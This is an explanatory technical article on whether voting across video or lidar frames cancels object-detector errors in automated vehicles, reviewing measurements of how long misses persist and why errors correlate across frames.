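# Do repeated frames cancel perception errors? Error persistence and the limits of multi-frame voting

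## What does voting over many frames promise, and what must be true for it to work?

Object detection is the task of locating and naming things in an image or laser scan, such as pedestrians, cars, aircraft and runways. Automated vehicles depend on it, as do many driver-assistance systems and some experimental aircraft. Since about 2015, the leading detectors have been deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of example images instead of using features that engineers designed by hand. They still make many mistakes. Research detectors ordinarily miss about a tenth of the objects in front of them, which is too many for a car to drive safely using a single image.

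A car's camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) typically delivers ten or more frames a second. A frame is one image or one lidar sweep that the software processes as one input. The simplest way engineers combine frames is multi-frame voting, in which the system accepts a result when at least $m$ of the last $n$ frames agree on it. They hope that good frames will outvote a bad one, and that a rather unreliable detector will become very reliable over a second or two.

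### Counting errors in one frame

For each frame, a detector outputs a list of objects, usually with a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score for each. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated emergency braking system built with YOLO, a widely used detector. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes, scores and classes for each cell, and the software then discards redundant boxes around the same object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a similar process for detectors in general, in which a model scores many overlapping candidate regions and a suppression step keeps only the best of those that overlap. Such a detector carries no information from one frame to the next.

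A detector can put an object in the wrong place. It can also fail to report a real object in a frame (a miss, or false negative) or report an object that is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). In traffic, a miss may mean that the car does not brake for someone, and a false alarm may make it brake hard when nothing is there.

To measure how often this happens, people draw boxes around every real object in a set of test images, and a program compares these boxes with the detector's. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) follows an earlier pedestrian benchmark and counts two boxes as a match if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. Each hand-drawn box can match only one detection. An unmatched hand-drawn box counts as a miss, and an unmatched detection counts as a false alarm. The per-frame miss rate, $p$, is the share of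 object-frames (one object in one frame) in which the detector misses the object. For example, if 500 pedestrians appear in 20 frames each, there are 10,000 object-frames, and 1,000 misses give $p = 0.1$. The rate is the same whether the detector misses all 500 people in two frames each or misses 50 people in all 20 of their frames.

$p$ also depends on the minimum confidence score at which the detector reports an object. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The pedestrian benchmark therefore plots misses against false alarms and averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

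Most systems also run a tracker on the detector's output. The tracker links detections over time and estimates which objects exist and how they move. It uses a motion model to predict where each known object should be in the new frame, matches the new detections to these predictions, and corrects its estimates. It can keep track of a pedestrian through a frame or two without a detection, but only if the detector has already reported that pedestrian.

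Many trackers also estimate the probability that each object exists. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracked car has a probability of existence of 0.999, and then the detector misses it in three consecutive frames. If each miss has a probability of 5% and the frames are independent, three misses in a row should happen once in 8,000 times. The car's absence therefore becomes the better explanation, and its probability of existence drops to about 0.11. The standard tracking model assumes by default that errors are independent.

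### One pedestrian, ten frames

Suppose a car drives through a town at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 10 frames a second. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and is in view for one second, while the car covers about 14 metres. That second is an encounter, a continuous period in which the vehicle must perceive one particular object. The critical window is the part of the encounter in which the system must detect the object to avoid harm. For simplicity, assume the window is the whole second, so it holds ten frames. A stricter analysis would count only the first five, because a detection in the last frame comes too late for the car to brake.

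A miss run is an unbroken series of frames in which the detector misses the same object. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every other frame has a miss rate of 50%, and its longest miss run is one frame. If it misses her in the first five frames and detects her in the next five, the miss rate is still 50%, but the car has travelled 7 metres before first detecting her. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recorded both quantities for one vehicle following another. The share of trials without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the miss runs had a much larger effect.

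Independence means that knowing one frame is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong. For example, if the detector misses the pedestrian in frame 3, it still has a 1 in 10 chance of missing her in frame 4. Persistence means that errors are positively correlated in time, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

### The argument and its formulas

Written out, the argument for relying on repeated frames has these premises:

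1. In every frame, the detector misses the pedestrian with the same probability $p$.
2. The frames err independently.
3. Harm requires a miss in all $n$ frames of the critical window or, where the system votes, detections in fewer than $m$ of them.

In the plain case, where one detection is enough, it follows that

$$P(\text{harm}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, this is 1 in 10 billion. With the stricter engineer's count of five frames, it is 1 in 100,000.

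The probability of ten misses in a row always equals the probability of a miss in frame 1, times the probability of a miss in frame 2 given a miss in frame 1, times the probability of a miss in frame 3 given misses in the first two, and so on. If misses are independent, each of these conditional probabilities equals the overall probability of a miss in that frame. If that probability is also the same for every frame, the product is that probability raised to the tenth power.

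The third premise reasonably attributes harm to a sequence of frames rather than a single frame. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, likewise distinguishes the component's errors in individual frames from the dangerous misperception, which is a pattern over several frames. For instance, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed.

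One detection in ten is a poor reason for an emergency stop, however, because a single false alarm would trigger it too. Hence the vote. If the system needs at least $m$ detections in $n$ frames, it fails to recognise the pedestrian when it gets anything from none to $m-1$ of them:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of frames with a detection, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those $k$ frames from the $n$. For $m = 1$ the sum has one term, $p^n$, as before.

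False alarms obey a similar formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian at one particular empty spot in a given frame. The probability that such a phantom gets through the vote is

$$P(\text{phantom accepted}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

The table applies both formulas to ten independent frames with a miss rate of 10% and, for illustration, a false alarm probability of 1%.

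| Detections needed out of 10 | Pedestrian not recognised | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 230 |
| 3 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 8,800 |
| 5 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 41 million |

With a voting threshold of three, misses are about 270,000 times rarer than in a single frame, and false alarms are nearly 90 times rarer. Moving the confidence threshold within a single frame cannot do this, because it makes one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common.

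Radar engineers call this rule binary integration. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (Kononov, 2025) applies it to ship detection from satellites. The votes come from the pixels of one radar image instead of successive frames, but the mathematics is the same. Requiring at least 1 detection in 10 pixels raises the detection probability from 0.369 for one pixel to 0.99 for the ship, but it also multiplies a small false alarm probability by roughly ten. Kononov therefore picks the smallest $m$ above 1 for which the vote gives a lower false alarm probability than a single pixel. For the pedestrian in the table, that would be $m = 2$.

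Expressions of this form also appear in automotive work. *Target Tracking* (2024) uses $1-(1-\delta)^N$ to calculate the probability that a car's radar tracks its target in at least one of $N$ attempts before a deadline. Borg and colleagues cap their pedestrian detector's false negative rate at 7% within 50 metres and add a separate requirement for sequences of five consecutive images at 10 frames a second.

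### Failures per hour

Safety engineers usually measure a system's failure rate per hour, the expected number of hazardous failures in an hour of operation, rather than its error rate per frame. The inverse of the hourly rate is the mean time between failures, so a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour means one failure in a million hours on average. An hourly rate is convenient because harm grows with exposure. It also lets engineers add up the contributions of different causes and compare a machine with a human driver, for whom a per-frame rate is undefined.

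*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts collisions as failures. It starts from a human driver who has a severe accident about once in $10^5$ hours and proposes that an automated vehicle should do 10 to 100 times better, or $10^6$ to $10^7$ hours between collisions. These targets are the paper's own, not limits from a standard, but the human baseline is supported by accident statistics. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019, which is one in about 130,000 hours at an average speed of 100 km/h.

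A million hours of driving, or 114 years without a break, contains 36 billion frames at 10 frames a second. If one bad frame were enough to cause a collision, a detector would have to make less than one error in all those frames. The lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested finds around 90% of objects. They call it an academic implementation and expect a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do significantly better, but the tested detector's error rate is more than a billion times too high.

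A low error rate per frame is not enough, because errors accumulate over a long drive or flight. With one error in a million frames, the chance of at least one error in an hour is about 3.5%. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report on neural networks in aviation by EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) and the company Daedalean, gives this accumulation as a reason for processing a network's output over time. Its proposed architecture for detecting other aircraft uses the neural network only on single images and handles everything that involves time with conventional tracking and filtering software.

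### The appeal

Comparing the two calculations shows why engineers like the argument. Suppose the car meets ten pedestrians an hour in the way described above. With a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing each one, it will miss one about once in a billion hours. The stricter of the two targets was once in ten million hours, so a detector that misses one object in ten in any single frame beats it by a factor of 100. This requires no extra hardware, because the camera was already delivering the extra frames.

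The exponent also magnifies every improvement. Halving the per-frame miss rate from 10% to 5% makes ten misses in a row about a thousand times less likely. Testing also looks easier, because a team can measure a 10% miss rate on a few thousand labelled examples instead of waiting for a failure that should occur once in a million hours.

In *Ready for takeoff*, a talk on certifying a vision system that finds the runway during landing, Durand (2023) gave an example in which the model fails with a probability of 5%. The notional requirement was one failure in 100,000 approaches, a rate 5,000 times lower. If four frames each had an independent 5% chance of failure, all four would fail together only once in 160,000 times, which would meet the requirement with well under a second of video. Durand did not make this argument. He proposed using the detector only within three nautical miles of the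 runway, where it fails less, and training it further on the cases it gets wrong.

### What has to be independent

All this assumes that errors are independent. The tracking and filtering software in EASA's architecture needs something close to that, namely errors that are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. The report gives a reason why this might hold. Successive images are similar but never identical, and some errors may come from an isolated quirk in the function the network has learned, in which case changing a single pixel might correct the output. The next frame would then be no more likely to fail than any other. The report also allows for the opposite case, in which scarce training data or an intrinsically hard scene makes an error in the next frame more likely than average.

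A radar designer can make repeated detections independent by changing the radar's emission frequency for every look at the target. *Time Allocation of a Set of Radars in a Multitarget Environment* (2009) takes this approach and uses the independence to compute the probability of detection over repeated looks. A camera filming the same pedestrian for a second makes no such change between frames.

If misses in the ten frames are independent, the pedestrian goes undetected once in 10 billion encounters. If a miss in frame 1 guaranteed misses in the other nine, she would go undetected once in ten encounters, as with a single frame. The per-frame miss rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them.

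## How long do detector errors last?

To tell these cases apart, researchers need recordings in which people have labelled every object and given it the same identity throughout. They can then follow one pedestrian through a recording and see which frames the detector missed them in. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, discards this information, as the miss rate does, because it treats each video frame as a separate image (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019, *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*).

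Few published studies appear to measure how long detector errors last, and most cover detectors from 2022 or earlier. They also use different sensors and define a miss differently, which limits comparisons between them.

### What persistence looks like in data

The most direct evidence would be how often a detector misses an object that it also missed in the previous frame. If errors were independent across frames, this repeat miss rate would equal the overall miss rate, $p$, so a detector with a 10% miss rate would find 90% of the objects it had missed one frame earlier. The share it finds is the recovery probability, $r$. If $r$ were 20%, the detector would miss a missed object again 80% of the time. Researchers seldom publish the repeat miss rate, although anyone with labelled sequences could compute it in an afternoon.

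Miss runs carry similar information. Under independence, each run continues into the next frame with probability $p$, so

$$P(\text{run lasts at least } k \text{ frames}) = p^{\,k-1}, \qquad \text{mean run} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

If a detector misses an object independently in each frame with probability $p = 0.1$, the mean run of misses lasts 1.1 frames, and only one run in 10,000 reaches five frames. If errors persist and the detector recovers with the same probability $r$ in every frame, the mean run lasts $1/r$ frames, or five frames for $r = 0.2$. A detector that misses 10% of object-frames in runs averaging five frames therefore cannot be making independent errors.

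A short mean run length can still hide a long run of missed frames. Suppose a test finds 90 runs of one missed frame each and one run of 90. The mean is about two frames, but half of all the missed frames belong to the one long run. A safety engineer would want the whole distribution, but most papers give only an average.

Papers also report the longest gap in an object's track and the time until the first detection, which is the length of the miss run at the start of an encounter. For the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, this first run is the one that matters, because the tracker can't help until it ends.

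### Waiting for the first detection

Mao and colleagues measured this delay in 120 clips from ImageNet VID, a public collection of labelled videos. The clips contain 666 objects in about 53,000 frames. They compared three camera detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.5. R-FCN and Faster R-CNN process every frame separately. DFF, a variant of R-FCN, uses less computation by analysing only every tenth frame in full and carrying the results over to the frames in between.

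As a benchmark, Mao and colleagues assumed independent frames with the same detection probability $d$ for every object. The chance that an object remains undetected after $W$ frames is then $(1-d)^W$, and the average delay determines $d$:

$$d = \frac{1}{\text{average delay} + 1}$$

| Detector | Average delay (frames) | Undetected after 100 frames | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
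| Faster R-CNN | 17.8 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| R-FCN | 33.5 | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| DFF | 43.3 | 14.3% | 10.2% |

After 100 frames, Faster R-CNN had still not found about 24 of the 666 objects, whereas the benchmark predicts three. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of ten frames of video from the same collection as about 0.3 seconds, so 100 frames is roughly three seconds.

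The excess looks smaller for the other two detectors, but the benchmark understates it because Mao and colleagues fitted $d$ to the same delays that they then tested. A few very long delays raise the average, which lowers $d$ and increases the number of long delays that the fit predicts. For R-FCN, the fit gives a detection probability of about 3% per frame, which is too low to produce its average precision of 64%. If R-FCN had an independent 50% chance of detecting an object in each frame, the average delay would be one frame instead of 33.

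Part of this delay occurs because objects tend to be smaller in their first few frames. The objects with the longest delays included very small, cut-off and largely hidden ones. The delay still matters because a car needs the first detection early in the encounter, when these detectors performed worst.

### Fifty frames on the Lyft recordings

For lidar, the most relevant figures come from Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They trained PointPillars, a widely used neural network for finding objects in lidar sweeps, on part of a driving dataset published by Lyft. On the rest, they counted the objects it missed and measured how long each miss lasted. The mean duration ranged from a few frames to about 50.

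Even the lower end of that range is far from what independent errors would produce. At the 80% to 99% detection accuracy that Popov and colleagues quote for good perception systems, runs of independent misses would average 1.01 to 1.25 frames. Both measures are in frames, so the comparison doesn't depend on frame rate.

To know what 50 frames means on the road, however, one has to convert them to seconds, and the paper's conversion is doubtful. Popov and colleagues feed mean durations of 20, 40 and 80 frames into an accident model, as rates of 4,500, 2,250 and 1,125 per hour. A rate of 4,500 per hour corresponds to a mean of 0.8 seconds. Twenty frames in 0.8 seconds is 25 frames a second, and the other two pairs give the same answer. (The paper prints the three durations as 3.2, 1 and 0.8 seconds, but the middle one should be 1.6.)

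The only frame rate stated in the paper is indeed 25 a second, but it belongs to HighD, a different dataset. HighD consists of drone footage of German motorways, and Popov and colleagues used it to estimate how often hazards arise. It seems that they applied the drone camera's rate to Lyft's lidar as well. Spinning lidars commonly run at about 10 sweeps a second, and figures in a companion paper imply 5 frames a second for Lyft. The choice matters a good deal:

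| Mean duration (frames) | At 25 frames a second | At 10 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 20 | 0.8 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 50 | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| 80 | 3.2 s | 8 s | 16 s |

If 5 frames per second is right, the measured range extends to 10 seconds instead of 2, and the durations in the accident model should be five times as long. A 50-frame miss would outlast the one-second encounter in the earlier example at either frame rate.

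Popov and colleagues also don't report the number of objects, what varies between the two ends of the range, or whether they left out objects hidden from the sensor, which no detector could have found. They assume that failure durations follow an exponential distribution, the continuous equivalent of a constant recovery probability, because it makes the calculation fast. If some objects are much harder to detect than others, the true distribution has more very short and very long failures than an exponential with the same mean.

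### Gaps on nuScenes

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore with cameras, lidar and radar. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced it, also introduced two duration metrics for trackers. Track initialisation duration is the time until the tracker first reports an object, and longest gap duration is the longest period for which it loses the object. If the tracker never finds the object, the whole length of its track counts for both. The reason given for the metrics is that a vehicle may tolerate many short interruptions better than one that lasts several seconds.

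*PolarMOT* (2022) lists the results of six trackers on the test scenes. The last two columns give the number of objects each tracker followed correctly for at least 80% of their time in view, and the number it followed correctly for at most 20%.

| Tracker | Time to first detection | Longest gap | Followed for at least 80% | For at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarMOT | 0.44 s | 0.66 s | 5,701 | 1,686 |
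| CenterPoint | 0.42 s | 0.72 s | 5,399 | 1,818 |
| AlphaTrack | 0.41 s | 0.76 s | 5,560 | 1,744 |
| OGR3MOT | 0.58 s | 0.78 s | 5,278 | 2,094 |
| EagerMOT | 0.45 s | 0.80 s | 5,303 | 1,842 |
| IPRL-TRI | 0.96 s | 1.38 s | 4,294 | 2,184 |

A second without a detection is serious for the pedestrian near the van, but it may not matter on an open road with 100 metres of visibility. The average gaps are coarse measurements because nuScenes has labels only twice a second. An average longest gap of 0.7 seconds covers between one and two labelled frames, and the metric misses anything that starts and ends between labels.

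The last two columns are more informative. Even PolarMOT lost 1,686 objects for most or all of their time in view, about one for every three or four that it followed almost throughout. Independent errors with the same probability for every object would hardly ever produce such a split. If a system with such errors finds 75% of objects in each frame, the chance that it finds a given object in two or fewer of ten labelled frames is about 1 in 2,400. Some of the lost objects were probably in view for only one or two labelled frames, where a single miss is enough to put them in the bottom group. That would explain part of the split, though it's hard to see how it could explain all of it.

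These figures describe trackers, whose output can be better or worse than the detections they receive. A tracker run offline can also use later frames to fill in earlier ones, which a vehicle cannot do in real time. When PolarMOT had to work in real time on the validation scenes, its longest gap rose from an average of 0.67 seconds to 0.90 seconds, and its time to first detection rose from 0.38 to 0.64 seconds.

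### Error models fitted to nuScenes

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, used nuScenes to get closer to the missing measurement. They replayed its recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared the output with the dataset's labels. They did this once with the front camera alone, once with lidar alone, and once with camera, lidar and radar together.

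They then fitted a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each object is either detected or missed. If $a$ is the probability that the system loses an object it has just detected, and $r$ is the recovery probability, the long-run miss rate is

$$p = \frac{a}{a + r}$$

If errors are independent from one step to the next, $a = p$ and $r = 1 - p$, so $a + r = 1$. The further this sum falls below 1, the longer errors persist. For example, $a = 0.02$ and $r = 0.18$ give a miss rate of 10% and miss runs averaging 5.6 steps. With $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$, the miss rate is the same but runs average 1.1 steps.

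To estimate these probabilities, Piazzoni and colleagues counted how often objects in the recordings passed from one state to the other. They counted separately for each zone around the car (30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep) and for four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to mostly visible. Where a zone contained few objects, they let neighbouring zones influence the estimate. This procedure gives the probability that a miss is followed by another miss for every zone and visibility level. Unfortunately, the paper publishes only maps of the overall detection probability, which falls with distance and occlusion, and not the transition probabilities that a reader would need to work out how long runs of misses last.

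The published values would have needed careful reading anyway. The labels are half a second apart, so each step of the chain lasts half a second and $r$ is the probability of recovery after that step, not after one camera frame. Piazzoni and colleagues also matched detections to labelled objects up to 10 metres away. A detection of one pedestrian could therefore count for another nearby, which would hide misses and shorten the measured runs of misses.

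They ran each of the three fitted models 500 times in each of three simulated town scenarios, and recorded both the detection rate and the longest interval without a detection. With lidar alone, or with all sensors, the car always stayed more than a metre from the obstacle. With the camera alone, in the scenario where a pedestrian crossed the road, the car came within a metre of her in 99.2% of runs. The cause was position error rather than long misses. The camera model detected her about as often as the lidar model did, but put her in the wrong place, so the car did not predict the collision.

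### Newer systems and detectors that use several frames

The most recent measurement uses data from a robot among pedestrians rather than a car on a road. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) used 27 test sequences from JRDB, a dataset that the robot recorded on a university campus. They gave the same detections, from one lidar-based pedestrian detector, to six published trackers and one of their own, so that the detector could not cause differences in the results. They then looked for gaps in which the detector missed a person it had detected continuously for at least half a second and later detected again.

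Gaps of a second or more were common enough to test the trackers on. One second into such a gap, the best tracker still reported the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases. The second best, built by Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, did so in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. Much of this is because many trackers are designed to stop reporting a person soon after the detections end. Some of them still store the person's identity without reporting it. When detections resumed after gaps of around 1.5 seconds, four trackers gave the person the same identity as before in 42% to 70% of cases.

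To find an upper bound, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados gave their tracker each person's true identity and movement, and it bridged 86.8% of the one-second gaps. Of everything they tested, the trackers were worst at continuing through missing detections. A detection counted only if it lay within 30 centimetres of the person's true position, so in some of the gaps the detector may have detected the person but placed the box badly. Those gaps would have disappeared with the 10-metre limit that Piazzoni and colleagues used.

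In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether five current camera detectors, two recent versions of YOLO and three based on transformers, could recognise a stop sign early enough to brake. They averaged the models' confidence in the sign at each distance and compared it with a threshold. At 48 km/h, their formula gives a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Fog and low sun impaired recognition most, and recognition also deteriorated with distance. This is a sensible test of whether detection comes in time, but an average over several models does not show how many frames in a row one of them misses the same sign.

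The evidence is mixed on whether detectors that take several frames as input have shorter miss runs. They could, since a clear view in one frame can help them interpret a poor one in the next. Mao and colleagues tested FGFA, which adds image features from earlier frames to those of the current one after correcting for movement. Compared with plain R-FCN, it raised average precision from 64.2% to 67.5%, but it also raised the average delay to first detection from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. The delay was longer in all three parts of the dataset and in a second set of videos. These average delays are lower than those in the table above because they cap each delay at 30 frames and combine six false alarm levels.

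In the example that Mao and colleagues examined, R-FCN's confidence fluctuated from frame to frame and soon jumped above the threshold. FGFA's confidence rose steadily and crossed it later, because combining frames had smoothed out the lucky detections along with the errors.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) found the opposite with a method designed to detect new objects quickly. On KITTI, a driving dataset with labels in every frame, the method had a shorter average delay than single-frame detectors at any given false alarm rate. Using several frames can evidently shorten the first run of misses, but only if the method is designed to do so, and average precision doesn't measure whether it succeeds.

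### Errors that vanish within a third of a second

Some errors are brief. Shankar and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-Vid-Robust to look for them. They picked a frame from each video and took up to ten frames before and ten after it. Human reviewers compared each neighbour with the chosen frame and discarded every pair in which the object or background had changed noticeably or the image had blurred. That left 1,109 chosen frames with about 19 near-identical neighbours each, all within about 0.3 seconds.

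The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the chosen frame with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbours. Across 45 image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it, the median drop on this set was 16 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for object detectors, with the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN dropping from 62.8% to 48.8%. In one pair of frames that look the same to a person, a detector labelled a fox correctly in the first and as a sheep in the second.

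These results partly support the idea that multi-frame voting can correct errors. A typical classifier in the study, fine-tuned on video, was right on 80.8% of the chosen frames and on 65.7% of the worst neighbours. So in at least 15% of the videos, it gave a right answer and a wrong one within a third of a second, with nothing visible to explain the change. A vote could correct some of those errors, as long as most of the neighbouring frames were right. The study doesn't show how often they were, because a video counts as a failure whether the model got one neighbour wrong or all of them.

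But the same two percentages also show that the errors are far from independent. If the classifier had an independent 80.8% chance of being right on each of 19 neighbours, it would be right on all of them in less than 2% of videos, but it was right on all of them in 65.7%. On a second test set, made from YouTube videos, the same type of classifier was right on 91.4% of single frames. Independence would predict a perfect series in about 20% of those videos, and Shankar and colleagues found 82.0%. Usually the classifier either recognised the object in every frame or had trouble that lasted. The reviewers had removed the pairs with visible changes, so ordinary footage would contain more flips, but probably not enough over a third of a second to close the gap.

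People who build trackers also encounter flicker. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes how YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, detects an object in some frames and misses it in others. The proposed method fills the gaps with data from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole images. But if YOLOv3 produces a false alarm in a single frame, the event data can make it persist in later frames.

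### Persistent false alarms

False alarms can also last without any such help. In one KITTI scene, a lidar detector built by Motro and Ghosh mistook a cluster of roadside objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles, for a car. It repeated the mistake over several sweeps, until the car carrying the lidar had moved far enough to view the cluster from another angle. If a tracker treats such detections as independent evidence, each repetition raises the probability it assigns to the object. The detector gave each of these detections only a 15% chance of being real, but in a simplified calculation Motro and Ghosh found that a standard tracker would assign the object a 99.8% probability of existing.

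Motro and Ghosh's results on 281 vehicles also give some evidence against long misses. When their tracker allowed for repeated false alarms, its accuracy score with a strong lidar detector rose from 81.4 to 86.6. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 points. The tracker already separately recognised when one object hid another, and they suggest that few unexpected misses remained. For that detector on those ten scenes, most of the misses that affected tracking may have happened because one object hid another.

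### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her. The sensors first registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which is enough time for more than 50 sweeps at ten sweeps a second.

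The system first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object. It switched between those two labels several times before changing to bicycle, briefly went back to unidentified object, and returned to bicycle about a second before the collision. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her movement history, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared and might be standing still.

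Piazzoni and colleagues describe a perception error as the leading cause of the crash, whereas the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. In either case, the duration of the error in the logs depends on what one counts. Each label lasted a few seconds at most, and some lasted much less, so a test that measured how long the system kept the same wrong label would have recorded a series of short errors. But the system failed to recognise a pedestrian for the whole encounter. Multi-frame voting would easily have confirmed that something was there, but would not have identified it as a pedestrian, however many frames it included.

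## Why do some errors last while others vanish after one frame?

A detector that works on single images has no memory and, in normal use, no randomness, so identical images produce identical output. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss her in every exact copy. Real frames differ slightly because the sensor adds new noise and the car and the pedestrian move. How long an error lasts therefore depends on how fast the image changes and how much it must change to correct the error.

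How long a miss lasts depends partly on how far the object's average confidence score is from the detection threshold. Suppose the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5, and noise and small movements shift a pedestrian's score by up to 0.1 either way. If her score averages 0.9, the detector finds her in every frame. If it averages 0.5, the detector finds her in about half the frames, and the misses are short. If it averages 0.2, the detector misses her until a larger change raises her score above 0.5.

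Important objects can score close to the detection threshold. *Safe Perception* (2022) tested the lidar detector PointPillars, which missed 90 objects in the zone that mattered for safety at a threshold of 0.5, and 20 at a threshold of 0.2. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the vehicle. Voting might recover some of the 70 objects that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, but hardly any of the 20 that scored lower.

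### Causes that outlast an encounter

Some errors last because their cause is a property of the object. A pedestrian wears the same dark coat in all ten frames, and a trailer with an odd outline keeps that outline. We can model this by giving each object its own difficulty, $\theta$, the probability that the detector misses that object in a frame.

Other causes are in the scene. A parked van hides a pedestrian until she has walked past it, low sun dazzles the camera until the road bends, and darkness lasts for hours. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a camera detector trained only on daytime recordings from nuScenes. It reached 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night on the dataset's combined score, which runs from 0 to 1. A version trained only on dry weather dropped from 0.385 in dry conditions to 0.320 in rain. A car that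 set off after dark with the first detector would have the same weakness throughout the journey, so even its misses of different pedestrians would be related.

An error can also recur in one place. The roadside objects that Motro and Ghosh's detector mistook for a car resembled one only from certain angles, but a fixed camera always sees a stationary object from the same angle. *Context R-CNN* (2019) presents a detector for fixed cameras, including wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Of its 100 most confident false alarms there, 97 turned out to be real animals that human labellers had missed. The other three were all the same tree, which the detector labelled a giraffe.

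*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) lists poles, billboards and parts of buildings as sources of false traffic sign detections, but its simulation of a mapping fleet places these false detections at random positions. A real billboard that resembles a sign stays where it is and may mislead every car that passes, so combining reports from many cars would probably remove fewer of these errors than the simulation suggests.

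Errors caused by gaps in the training data last longest, because the detector will do badly on the affected objects or views until somebody retrains it. In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues tested two detectors on pictures that a humanoid robot took while a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of it. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects and RetinaNet 48.5%, compared with 28.8% and 32.7% on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed too few objects from such unusual angles.

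### Where a detector loses an object

They also examined the internal steps of the two detectors. Both start from anchor boxes, which are preset boxes of various sizes and shapes that densely cover the image. Faster R-CNN first picks the 1,000 or so regions that seem most likely to contain an object. RetinaNet treats every anchor box as a candidate, giving 163,206 candidates in a 640-by-480-pixel image. A regressor then adjusts each box to fit the object, and a classifier scores the box for every class. Finally, where boxes overlap, the software keeps only the one with the highest score.

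For each object the detectors missed in COCO, Miller and colleagues followed the boxes through these steps until they found the step that failed.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The regressor moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
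| A badly placed box outscored a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last three rows are classifier failures, which together caused 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. So in most misses, the detector had a well-placed box around the object but scored it too low. This fits the example above, where an object can stay below the threshold for many frames. The study used still images, so it can't show how long any of these failures lasts.

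The mix of failures depended on the images and hardly changed when the part of the network that extracts image features was replaced. On images from robots exploring underground, the classifier mistaking objects for background accounted for 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. On the images of books, bottles and cups, the most common failure was confusing one class with another. For a vehicle, a wrong label is usually less serious than mistaking an object for background, because the planning software still receives a detection.

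### Errors that last one frame

A detector can also lose an object for a single frame when nothing visible has changed. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022) illustrates one cause with a row of four pixels, two black on the left and two white on the right. A convolutional layer, the basic component of many image networks, finds the edge between black and white. If the picture shifts by half a pixel, the edge falls inside one pixel, which turns grey. The sharp step becomes two smaller ones, and the layer no longer finds an edge.

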